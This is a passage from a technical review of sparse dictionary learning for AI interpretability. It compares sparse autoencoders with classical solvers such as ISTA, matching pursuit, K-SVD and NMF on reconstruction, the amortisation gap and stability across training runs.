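The two methods also select different atoms. CoX-LMM starts from vectors at which the model is about to name an object visible in the picture, where one would most expect visual and linguistic representations to overlap. The SAE has to reconstruct every token, including function words and punctuation, and many of its atoms have no visual counterpart. The SAE's 19 out of 1,000 is therefore a rate of agreement under a strict test on a broad sample of atoms, whereas CoX-LMM's 20 out of 20 is guaranteed in advance. A fair comparison would require describing the images and the words of each CoX-LMM atom separately and applying the same threshold. The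 closest measure Parekh and colleagues report is CLIPScore, a continuous score of how well an atom's words match the images.

### What one dictionary for all inputs offers and costs

With a single dictionary, researchers can test whether a concept recurs in different contexts, such as whether the same atom is active for black dogs, black cats and the word "black" in a question. CoX-LMM's separate dictionaries do not allow this. Researchers can also compare any two inputs atom by atom. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this for a picture of an Irish police car and its nearest neighbours to see which concepts the images shared.

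SAEs can also be used to study a model's errors, because their training data can include cases where the model describes something that isn't there, which CoX-LMM's selection of images excludes. Nobody has to choose words in advance to train an SAE, so unexpected concepts can appear.

Labelling the atoms takes most of the effort. Someone can look through CoX-LMM's 20 atoms for "dog" in a few minutes. Lanza and colleagues needed about 30 hours on two high-end graphics cards to process 5,000 atoms, less than 4 per cent of the dictionary. At that rate, all 131,072 would take more than a month. For each atom, Liao and colleagues' method describes ten images and ten texts, then makes two summaries and a comparison. A dictionary of 114,688 atoms would require about 2.6 million requests to a model, and each layer has its own dictionary. The labels also don't carry over to a retrained SAE, since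 separate training runs can produce different atoms.

Even when every atom in the dictionary is labelled, the code for one image can be too large for a person to read directly. An SAE that keeps 256 atoms for each of 576 patches produces up to 147,456 non-zero weights per image at one layer, so a researcher still has to average over patches or select the strongest atoms to make sense of it.

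## Iterative solvers compared with trained encoders

An SAE's encoder computes a code in one pass, whereas the solvers behind CoX-LMM and SpLiCE start from scratch for each vector and adjust the weights repeatedly until they converge. An SAE amortises this calculation, meaning that most of the computation is done once, in training the encoder, and each later code takes very little. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that the encoder's code may be worse than the best one available from the same dictionary. This shortfall, called the amortisation gap, arises because atoms overlap.

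### Four classical algorithms

ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) solves a lasso problem like SpLiCE's, with the dictionary held fixed. It minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over non-negative codes:

1. Start with z = 0.
2. Compute the remainder r = x − Dz.
3. For every atom d, add η(d·r) to its weight, where η is a small step size.
4. Subtract ηλ from every weight and replace negative results with zero.
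5. Go back to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

Every round updates all the weights, so an atom can gain a weight early and lose it later. FISTA, which Bhalla and colleagues used to learn dictionaries from COCO, adds momentum and needs fewer rounds.

Starting from z = 0, the first iteration of ISTA gives max(0, ηDᵀx − ηλ). A ReLU encoder has the same form, with E = ηDᵀ and every bias equal to −ηλ. An SAE encoder therefore amounts to one iteration of ISTA with learned weights and biases instead of fixed ones.

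Matching pursuit, which dates from 1993, adds one atom at a time:

1. Start with r = x and all weights at zero.
2. Find the atom whose dot product with r is largest in absolute size.
3. Add this dot product to the atom's weight, and subtract the atom's contribution from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the code has K atoms.

Orthogonal matching pursuit adds a least-squares refit of all the weights each time it chooses a dictionary element. The refit takes more computation but corrects weights that were wrong at first.

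K-SVD learns the dictionary as well:

1. Start with random atoms.
2. Encode every vector with one of the two pursuits, using at most K atoms.
3. For one atom, take the vectors that use it and subtract the contributions of all their other atoms. The single direction that best fits what is left, its leading singular vector, becomes the new atom, and the fit also supplies the new weights.
4. Do the same for every other atom, then return to step 2.

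### Two overlapping atoms

Let the atoms be d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), with a dot product of 0.8, and let x = (2.8, 0.6). Since x = 2d₁ + d₂, the correct code is (2, 1).

An encoder that only takes inner products with the atoms gives (2.8, 2.6). Each number includes a contribution from the other atom: 2.8 is 2 + 0.8 × 1, and 2.6 is 1 + 0.8 × 2. The two atoms look almost equally strong, although one has twice the weight of the other in x. Rebuilding x from this code gives (4.88, 1.56), which is far from the original.

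Orthogonal matching pursuit begins with d₁, which has the larger dot product, and gives it a weight of 2.8, leaving a remainder of (0, 0.6). It then adds d₂ and refits both weights to exactly (2, 1).

Plain matching pursuit chooses the same two atoms but doesn't refit their weights. The dot product of d₂ with the remainder is 0.36, so the code after two steps is (2.8, 0.36). Further steps would move the code towards (2, 1), first by adding −0.288 to the weight on d₁, then 0.23 to the weight on d₂, and so on. ISTA also approaches (2, 1) gradually, and it takes longer when the atoms overlap more. With η = 0.5 and a negligible penalty, its first two rounds give (1.4, 1.3) and (1.58, 1.39), and 20 rounds give (1.94, 1.06).

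A standard result guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit recovers every code with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active atoms, where μ is the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute dot product between any two atoms. Here μ = 0.8, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active atom. The algorithm still found two, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### What one pass can and cannot undo

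A trained encoder can use rows that differ from the atoms. In this example, the rows (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) give the correct code (2, 1) in one pass. The first row is orthogonal to d₂ and the second to d₁, so each row's output depends only on the coefficient of its own atom. Such rows exist whenever the atoms are linearly independent, which is possible only if they do not outnumber the dimensions.

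With a third atom, d₃ = (−0.96, −0.28), every vector in the plane still has exactly one non-negative code with at most two atoms, and a solver could find it by trying the three pairs. But no encoder row can return the right weight for d₃ in every mixture of d₃ with d₁ or with d₂, because the row would have to be orthogonal to both d₁ and d₂. In two dimensions only (0, 0) is, and that row gives zero for d₃ too. Adding a bias doesn't help, because the output would then be the same constant for every strength of d₃.

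O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove the general result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. If vectors can combine two or more atoms, an encoder that recovers every code must make ED the identity matrix. With k atoms, the identity has rank k, but ED has rank at most p because it passes through only p dimensions. A one-pass encoder for an overcomplete dictionary must therefore get some codes wrong, even where recovery is possible according to compressed sensing theory. The proof is for ReLU, but the argument extends to TopK and JumpReLU, which also leave the numbers above the cut-off unchanged.

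This worst-case result rules out an encoder that is exactly right on every possible code, but an encoder could still be nearly right on the codes that usually occur. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier proofs of successful one-pass recovery assumed random codes and an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary, so they do not conflict with the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers, such as LISTA, a 2010 design that turns each round of ISTA into a network layer with trained weights. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that LISTA matches FISTA's solutions in 10 to 20 layers, while FISTA needs more than 100 rounds.

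### How much the gap matters

O'Neill and colleagues compared iterative solvers with trained encoders on synthetic vectors with known atoms and codes. Each vector had 8 dimensions and combined 3 of 16 atoms. They tested an ordinary SAE, an SAE with an MLP encoder, sparse coding with an iterative solver, and a hybrid that kept the SAE's dictionary but solved for each code. They scored each method by the correlation between the learned weights and the true ones.

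With the true dictionary supplied, the hybrid scored highest, and the MLP scored nearly 10 per cent above the SAE. When each method learned its own dictionary, sparse coding scored more than 10 per cent above the other three, which were close together. Solving for the codes helped a great deal with the right atoms but very little with the SAE's atoms.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 synthetic concepts and test vectors that combined concepts in ways absent from the training data. The task was to predict whether one concept was strongly active. FISTA with the true dictionary gave about 97 per cent accuracy for every number of concepts tested. FISTA with an SAE's dictionary was barely more accurate than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the SAE's atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

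Learning the dictionary with FISTA worked well for up to 500 concepts, with 92 per cent accuracy compared with 83 per cent for a linear classifier on the raw vectors. It failed too at 5,000 concepts, where the learned atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary limits SAEs more than the encoder does. Their effects are hard to separate, however, because the two train together. An atom changes only when the encoder activates it, so an encoder that confuses overlapping atoms also causes the dictionary to learn the wrong directions.

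Iterative solvers have a smaller and less consistent advantage on real language models. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 atoms per dictionary, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which examples would activate the atom. F1 measures the accuracy of these predictions and has a maximum of 1.

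| Encoder | Relative squared error | Active atoms | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The iterative solver used about half as many atoms as the SAE, so its larger error does not show that it solved the problem less well. This count excludes weights below 0.00001, because none of the solver's weights were exactly zero. O'Neill and colleagues also say they had not optimised the solver for this scale. The clearest result is the MLP's higher F1, which is evidence against the worry that a more powerful encoder would find concepts that are less natural.

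Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the codes to classify texts. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8 per cent for the dictionary learned with FISTA, 94.6 for a TopK SAE and 95.6 for the model's raw vectors. FISTA was more accurate than the SAE on all eight datasets, but codes from either method were little or no better than the raw vectors. None of the datasets tested new combinations of concepts, where the synthetic experiments had found the largest differences.

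### Matching pursuit inside an autoencoder

MP-SAE is trained by gradient descent, as usual, but replaces the encoder with a fixed number of matching pursuit steps. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, designed it because one-pass encoders favour nearly orthogonal atoms, the only ones that inner products can measure accurately. Gradients flow back through all the steps to the dictionary, and there is no separate encoder matrix to train. No step increases the error, so a user can use more atoms after training to improve the reconstruction, whereas a TopK SAE often gets worse when K changes.

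Costa and colleagues first tested MP-SAE on the MNIST handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and 10 steps. The atoms with the largest average weights looked like whole digits, and MP-SAE tended to choose them first. It then added pen strokes to refine the shape. Its dictionary atoms overlapped more than those of the one-pass SAEs, but the atoms it chose for any one image overlapped less. After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the atom just chosen, so a near-duplicate of that atom would account for little of it.

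The same team studied hierarchies in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), using a synthetic tree of 20 concepts. Three of the 11 parent concepts had three children each. Parents were orthogonal to their children, while siblings could overlap. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the children's directions with their parents'. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of relation when the siblings' similarity was low or moderate. At high similarity, it lost the structure among siblings first.

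The two-atom example suggests why. MP-SAE chooses the largest dot product, not the largest absolute one, so it would stop with weights (2.8, 0.36) because no atom has a positive dot product with the remainder after two steps. Training can avoid the error by replacing d₂ with (0, 1), the direction of the part of d₂ perpendicular to d₁, since x is exactly 2.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1). This is sensible if d₁ is a parent and the new atom is what a child adds to it, but if d₁ and d₂ are overlapping siblings, the dictionary has lost one of them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues raise the related objection that matching pursuit inflates the weight of the atom it picks first and cannot remove an atom chosen by mistake.

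MP-SAEs with 25 atoms per dimension, trained on the last layers of the vision-language models CLIP and SigLIP, explained more of the variance than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with similar numbers of active atoms. The same was true for two encoders trained only on images.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* also reports training MP-SAE on CLIP's vectors for COCO images and captions together. Each atom's score was its average weight on images divided by the sum of its average weights on images and captions, so 1 means images only and 0 means captions only. The atoms of ordinary SAEs clustered near the two extremes, as Papadimitriou and colleagues had found, while many of MP-SAE's fell in between. The paper suggests that MP-SAE's early steps remove what is specific to images or to text, leaving what they share. SpLiCE's centring has a similar purpose. But a score near 0.5 shows only that an atom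 is active for both images and captions, which may be unrelated. The atom that Liao and colleagues found for pug faces and the word "umpire" could also score 0.5.

Like ordinary SAEs, MP-SAE encodes each image patch separately. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this is a mistake for images, because neighbouring patches usually show the same object. Their Spatial-SAE splits each patch's code into a part that should agree with its neighbours and a part for local detail. It recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, and on DINOv2 its atoms covered whole regions more often, though with less fine detail. Even a perfect solver for single patches would not have achieved this improvement, because its objective leaves out the neighbours.

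### K-SVD on millions of embeddings

Classical K-SVD is too slow for data on this scale. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) made it practical mainly by reorganising the computation. The algorithm computes all dot products between atoms in advance, so each matching pursuit step needs only a search and a vector addition. Many processors update different atoms at the same time, and the data is processed in batches of 65,536 vectors.

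The experiments used 2.6 million vectors each from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 4,096 or 16,384 atoms and K set to 20, 40 or 80. This is far less data than the billions of tokens used to train some SAEs, but adding more did not improve the fit. With 4,096 atoms and K = 20, a full run on Gemma's vectors took about eight minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors, while ordinary K-SVD would take an estimated 30 days or more. CoX-LMM takes more than eight minutes for a single word, although its time includes extracting the vectors.

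The running time depends heavily on K and the number of atoms. With 4,096 atoms, one batch took 5 seconds at K = 20 and 338 seconds at K = 80. At the slower rate, a full run of 40 batches would take almost four hours. With 16,384 atoms and K = 80, a batch took only 42 seconds, because each atom occurs in fewer vectors and its update involves less data.

Valentin and colleagues evaluated the dictionaries with six measures from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs:

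- Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original vector.
- Automatic interpretability measures how well a language model's explanation of an atom predicts where it is active.
- Absorption concerns atoms for a general concept that stay inactive in cases a more specific atom has taken over.
- Sparse probing tests classification from a few atoms.
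- Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few atoms rids a classifier of an unwanted cue.
- Attribute-value entanglement tests whether one can change one fact about something without changing others.

On Gemma with 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on everything except automatic interpretability and one sparse probing result. It roughly matched the newer SAEs except on automatic interpretability, where it was weaker. Trends on Pythia were similar for the five measures that had SAE results for comparison. A Matryoshka version of DB-KSVD, which fits groups of atoms in sequence, improved automatic interpretability and absorption at 4,096 atoms but did slightly worse on loss recovered and spurious correlation removal.

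In their vision test, Valentin and colleagues compared DB-KSVD with a TopK SAE, both with 4,096 atoms, on DINOv2 vectors for about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, one vector per picture. DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without text, so the test is not direct evidence about vision-language models. Sparse probing measured how well a single atom could identify an ImageNet class. To score interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each atom from its top images, and the score was the correlation between the atom's weights on images and the CLIP similarity of those images to the description.

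| Model (dimensions) | K | Explained variance, SAE / DB-KSVD | Sparse probing, SAE / DB-KSVD | Interpretability, SAE / DB-KSVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S (384) | 16 | 0.749 / 0.801 | 0.907 / 0.833 | 0.781 / 0.796 |
| DINOv2-S (384) | 32 | 0.812 / 0.875 | 0.915 / 0.851 | 0.723 / 0.817 |
| DINOv2-S (384) | 64 | 0.866 / 0.942 | 0.924 / 0.861 | 0.694 / 0.803 |
| DINOv2-B (768) | 16 | 0.747 / 0.765 | 0.924 / 0.846 | 0.794 / 0.804 |
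| DINOv2-B (768) | 32 | 0.794 / 0.817 | 0.932 / 0.893 | 0.797 / 0.802 |
| DINOv2-B (768) | 64 | 0.833 / 0.874 | 0.942 / 0.926 | 0.778 / 0.803 |

In every comparison, DB-KSVD reconstructs better and the SAE better isolates a class in one atom. Matching pursuit computed the codes for both, so the table compares only the dictionaries and excludes the SAE's encoder. This may have put the SAE at a disadvantage, since its atoms were trained with a different encoder. About half of DB-KSVD's weights were negative, compared with about 5 per cent of the SAE's. An atom used with both positive and negative weights can reconstruct more, but it may also represent two different things, which would be consistent with DB-KSVD's weaker probing scores.

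### Do similar scores mean a common limit?

Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limit, but their own results give reasons for doubt. The scores differ on some measures, and on those at least one method must be short of the limit. Many of DB-KSVD's smaller dictionaries for Gemma also contain almost identical atoms, especially at low K, so those dictionaries could be improved.

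The known recovery guarantees don't establish the best possible score either, because recovery may still succeed where they don't apply, as it did in the two-atom example. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a large dictionary can be expected to have a coherence of at least about 1/√2304, or 1/48. At that coherence, the condition above guarantees recovery of up to 24 active atoms, which covers K = 20 but not 40 or 80. With near-duplicates in the dictionary, it guarantees recovery of one atom at most.

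Two methods can perform about equally well and both be far from the optimum, so similar SAEBench scores don't show that SAEs are close to it. In synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues with 5,000 concepts, SAEs and the dictionary learned with FISTA recovered the true codes about equally badly, while the true dictionary gave almost perfect results. But since a method without a one-pass encoder does about as well as SAEs on SAEBench, that encoder is probably not what limits SAEs on most of these measures.

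Both methods could also get stuck at a suboptimal solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens in SAEs. It assumes that concepts are directions with non-negative strengths, and that they are so rare that they hardly ever occur together. If which atoms respond to which concepts is also fixed, the loss is convex in the dictionary D for a fixed encoder, and convex in the encoder for a fixed D. It is not convex in both together, so training can reach a point where changing either one alone brings no improvement, although a better solution exists.

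Their smallest example has two concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two atoms, only the stronger of which can be active at a time. Suppose the first atom is (½, ½) and its encoder row is (1, 1), while the second atom and its row are zero. Both concepts activate the first atom with weight 1, so both reconstructions are (½, ½), for a total squared error of 1. The gradient is zero, so training stops with one polysemantic atom and one dead one, even though giving each concept its own atom would reduce the error to zero.

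Tang and colleagues prove that if an encoder can divide the concepts among the atoms in a way that gives some atom more than one concept, then a spurious minimum of this kind exists for that division. One such division is absorption, where, for example, one atom responds only to border collies and the "dog" atom responds to every other breed. The theorem doesn't establish how often training ends up in one of these minima. Tang and colleagues also show that even a loss of zero doesn't guarantee the right atoms.

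With an L1 penalty, the classical objective is convex in D when Z is fixed and in Z when D is fixed, but not in both together, so a method that alternates between them can also stop at a poor solution. A solver has the advantage of comparing every atom with every vector, so an atom that has never been active can still come into use.

Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called feature anchoring, which ties some atoms and their encoder rows to known directions during training. They tested it on CLIP's ViT-B/32 using SAEs with 16,384 atoms, 30 of which they anchored to the average vectors of ImageNet classes. The mean cosine similarity between class averages and the best-matching encoder rows rose from 0.52 to 0.85 for a TopK SAE and from 0.68 to 0.86 for a Matryoshka SAE.

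The improvement is large for so few anchors, but part of it may come from what the class averages have in common. CLIP's image vectors all lie in one cone, so a row that points towards one class average also points partly towards the others. Their synthetic benchmark is a fairer test, because they scored only concepts they had not anchored. The share of these that a TopK SAE recovered rose from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent. The 84.9 per cent starting point contrasts with the failures that Barin-Pacela and colleagues report, but this benchmark has only 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, so the concepts can be nearly orthogonal, which is when one-pass encoders work best.

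## Reconstruction error and stability across training runs

If training can stop at different solutions, two runs on the same data may produce different dictionaries. If a "sled dog" atom appears in one run but not the next, a researcher can hardly claim to have discovered how the model represents sled dogs. A dictionary should therefore reconstruct the vectors well and be similar across runs. In the most direct comparison so far, SAEs reconstructed the vectors better, but classical factorisation produced more stable dictionaries.

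### Factorisation and SAEs on four image encoders

Fel and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in the *Archetypal SAE* paper by fitting Semi-NMF, Convex-NMF and three kinds of SAE (ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU) to the same vectors. Convex-NMF keeps the weights non-negative, as Semi-NMF does, but also builds every atom as a weighted average of data vectors. The vectors came from running four image encoders (ConvNeXt, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT) on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. DINOv2 alone supplied more than 250 million patch vectors, and training passed over the data 50 times.

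At equal sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed better on all four encoders, while the factorisations were more consistent across runs. These are the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms, about 200 of them active in each code. A stability of 1 means the runs produced the same dictionary.

| Method | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 |
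| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The last row is Fel and colleagues' own method, which they designed to combine both strengths.

Apart from the offset b, every SAE solution also satisfies the constraints of Semi-NMF, so the best possible Semi-NMF dictionary must reconstruct about as well as the SAE or better at the same sparsity. Semi-NMF's weaker reconstruction therefore reflects how the researchers searched for the dictionary, which was by gradient descent with an L1 penalty. The ReLU SAE also has an L1 penalty and still explained 83.9 per cent of the variance, so shrinkage is at most part of the reason. This argument does not extend to Convex-NMF, whose atoms are more restricted. Some classical methods reconstruct better than an SAE, as DB-KSVD did against a TopK SAE on DINOv2 vectors. SpLiCE's low cosines come with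 a fixed vocabulary.

Of the four encoders, only SigLIP belongs to a vision-language model. It is the image encoder in a pair trained, like CLIP, to match images with captions. None of the four is a language model, so the comparison does not cover the language model's residual stream, which CoX-LMM factorises.

No published work appears to test Semi-NMF and an SAE on the same large multimodal model. Parekh and colleagues compared Semi-NMF only with PCA, K-means and simpler baselines. *SAE++* compares its own SAE with a Matryoshka SAE on Qwen3-VL, but includes no factorisation method in that comparison. The two SAEs' errors were within about 7 per cent of each other at three matched levels of sparsity. For text-only language models, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies Semi-NMF to the activations inside MLP blocks. *Understanding AI from the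 Inside* reports that Semi-NMF has been competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, and that large-scale systematic comparisons are still scarce.

### What a stability of 0.5 means

To measure stability, Fel and colleagues rescale every atom to length 1 and compute its cosine with every atom of the other dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and the score is the average cosine of the pairs:

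stability(D, D′) = the maximum, over all pairings, of (1/k) Σ dᵢ · d′ᵢ

where d′ᵢ is the atom paired with dᵢ. The order of the atoms therefore doesn't matter. The definition also lets an atom pair with the reverse of another atom, although with non-negative weights the two would represent different things. Fel and colleagues compared four runs that differed only in their random seed, and saw a similar trend when they changed 5 or 10 per cent of the data.

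They take TopK's score of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts recur in a second run and the other half are new. The score cannot show this because it is an average cosine. In a dictionary with two atoms, the score is 0.5 if one atom recurs exactly (cosine 1) and the other is paired with an atom at right angles to it (cosine 0). The score is also 0.5 if both atoms are paired with atoms 60 degrees away (cosine 0.5 each), even though neither has recurred.

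Unrelated dictionaries also score above zero, because each atom is compared with many others and only its best match counts. Among 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given atom typically has a cosine of about 0.13. The chance level is higher in smaller spaces. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the chance level from the statistics of random unit vectors, and reports an average best cosine of 0.73 for TopK SAEs on a tiny transformer with 128 dimensions. That is only 2.44 times the chance level, which implies a chance level of about 0.3.

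*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts an atom as recurring across training runs if its best match has a cosine similarity above 0.7. Its stricter count also requires the encoder rows to match, because two atoms can point in the same direction but respond to different inputs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made such a count in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms each, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, a text-only language model. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, an atom recurred in about three quarters of the runs. Most atoms recurred in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. For this model, atoms therefore divide roughly into those that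 recur and those that don't, with well over half recurring.

The atoms that did not recur also mattered less. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned punctuation or word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable atoms for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable atoms still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

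These atoms were not pure noise, since those from one run spanned much the same subspace as those from another. The runs seem to have learned a similar subspace but divided it into different atoms. This resembles the ambiguity of unconstrained matrix factorisation, where mixing the atoms can produce another set that fits equally well. If so, the subspace would be more dependable to study than any single atom in it.

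TopK SAEs can also score higher with a different setup. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) also trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 patches from ImageNet and measured an average matched cosine of 0.836, compared with Fel and colleagues' 0.542. They rescaled all inputs to length 1, initialized the offset at the geometric median of the data and the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder, and used an auxiliary loss against dead atoms. Their dictionary had 4,096 atoms with 40 active, instead of 2,000 with about 200 active. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which change helped, but the 0.29 difference equals most of the gap between TopK and Semi-NMF in Fel and colleagues' table.

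### Keeping atoms close to the data

Fel and colleagues attribute the instability of SAEs to the freedom of their atoms, which can end up anywhere in the space, including in directions unrelated to any real vector. Their archetypal SAE removes this freedom. Each atom is a weighted average of reference vectors c₁, c₂ and so on:

d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

The weights w are non-negative and sum to 1, so the atom lies in the convex hull of the reference vectors, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. With two reference vectors, the hull is the line segment between them. This constraint comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994.

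Using all 250 million patch vectors as references would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 K-means cluster centres. Training adjusts the weights w and leaves the centres fixed. Because the centres do not reach the outer edge of the data, a relaxed version lets each atom move a limited distance δ from its weighted average of the centres. The encoder stays the same, so the method works with any kind of SAE, including TopK. On DINOv2, the relaxed version matched TopK's reconstruction and Semi-NMF's stability.

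Fel and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries, but it does not explain this result. When both runs use the same data, the bound is no tighter than the largest possible distance between two sets of atoms inside the hull, so two dictionaries with nothing in common could satisfy it.

### The shared starting point

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the high stability. In Fel and colleagues' code, each atom starts with a weight of 1 on a single cluster centre and 0 on the rest. Separate runs use the same centres, so they start with identical dictionaries, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random ones. The archetypal runs may agree at the end because they never moved far from their common start.

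Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that start apart converge. To test for stabilisation, they trained pairs of SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small text-only language model, and tracked the distance between the two dictionaries. This distance is 1 minus the cosine between each atom and the nearest atom in the other run, averaged over all atoms. Each SAE had 4,096 atoms, with 20 active per token, and was trained on 50 million tokens.

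With the shared start, the distance between archetypal runs stayed at zero. Brzozowski and Chung then gave each archetypal run random weights over the same centres. The distance began at about 0.88, roughly the distance between unrelated random directions, and fell to about 0.35. The distance between plain TopK SAEs with random starts fell to about 0.17, so in this test the constraint slowed convergence between runs.

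A second experiment separated the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint. It followed the public notebook for the *Archetypal SAE* paper, which uses DINOv2 patches from pictures of rabbits. It then repeated the procedure on Pythia-160M. The distance here uses the one-to-one pairing, so it equals 1 minus the stability score.

| SAE | DINOv2, distance | DINOv2, explained variance | Pythia, distance | Pythia, explained variance |
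|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, K-means start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, K-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the cluster centres is more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructs better. With its constraint switched off, the archetypal SAE gave the same figures as this TopK SAE, because the two are then the same model. In these runs, the whole advantage in stability comes from the starting point, and the constraint reduces it.

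The evidence comes from one class of images and one layer of one language model, without a search for better settings. The random-start result may also arise because agreement develops slowly. *Timescale Separation* found that reconstruction on its tiny transformer levelled off by epoch 20, while agreement between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. The archetypal runs might therefore catch up with longer training. Even so, Fel and colleagues' experiment cannot show that the constraint makes independent runs agree, because it included no independent archetypal dictionaries. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

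Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has other benefits, such as atoms that are easier to relate to real examples.

### Cosines measured far from the origin

A second objection is that the cosine between two vectors depends on where the origin is. The atoms (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, almost entirely because both have 3 as their first coordinate. If (3, 0, 0) is the mean of the data, subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. SpLiCE removes the same kind of offset from CLIP's vectors by centring them.

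Any method that keeps its atoms near an uncentred mean will look more stable than it is. Brzozowski and Chung found that the average cosine similarity between two K-means centres was 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia-160M before centring, and practically zero for both afterwards.

It is uncertain how far this affects the published scores. Fel and colleagues write in *Archetypal SAE* that they standardised every coordinate, which would remove the problem because it includes subtracting the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library, but Fel and colleagues may have prepared the data for the full experiments elsewhere. The objection about the shared start does not depend on whether Fel and colleagues centred their data, since Brzozowski and Chung centred the vectors in both of their own experiments.

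### Do the objections apply to the classical methods?

Brzozowski and Chung did not test Semi-NMF or Convex-NMF, whose high stability could in principle have the same causes. The first thing to check is how both methods were initialised, but the *Archetypal SAE* paper describes only their optimiser and penalty and gives starting values only for the archetypal dictionary.

According to the Kempner Institute's *Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization (Semi-NMF)* page, the Semi-NMF in its software library can start with random codes and compute the first dictionary from them by matrix inversion. Separate seeds would then start from different codes, without a shared set of K-means centres. If Fel and colleagues used this option, the main objection does not apply to their Semi-NMF result. However, the page does not describe their experiment, and it reverses the sign constraints, making the atoms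 non-negative and the codes unrestricted.

Convex-NMF is a harder case. The Kempner Institute's *Convex Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (Convex NMF)* page lists two ways to start, from a Semi-NMF solution or from random non-negative weights on the data vectors. With thousands of vectors, random weights make each atom an average of nearly all the data, so the atoms in every run begin close to the data mean. If the data is centred, that mean is zero and the atoms' initial directions are effectively random. Otherwise, all atoms in all runs begin with almost the same direction, so the runs nearly share a starting point.

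The problem with uncentred cosines may affect both factorisations. Fel and colleagues report each dictionary's stable rank, from which one can calculate the share of the atoms' total squared length that lies along their strongest common direction. The share is 19 per cent for Semi-NMF, 15 per cent for Convex-NMF and 17 per cent for the relaxed archetypal SAE, but only 0.7 per cent for TopK. Each of the three most stable dictionaries therefore has a strong common direction, which raises the cosines between its atoms whatever they represent. But two atoms with nothing else in common would have a cosine of only about 0.2, so the common direction alone cannot produce a score of 0.925.

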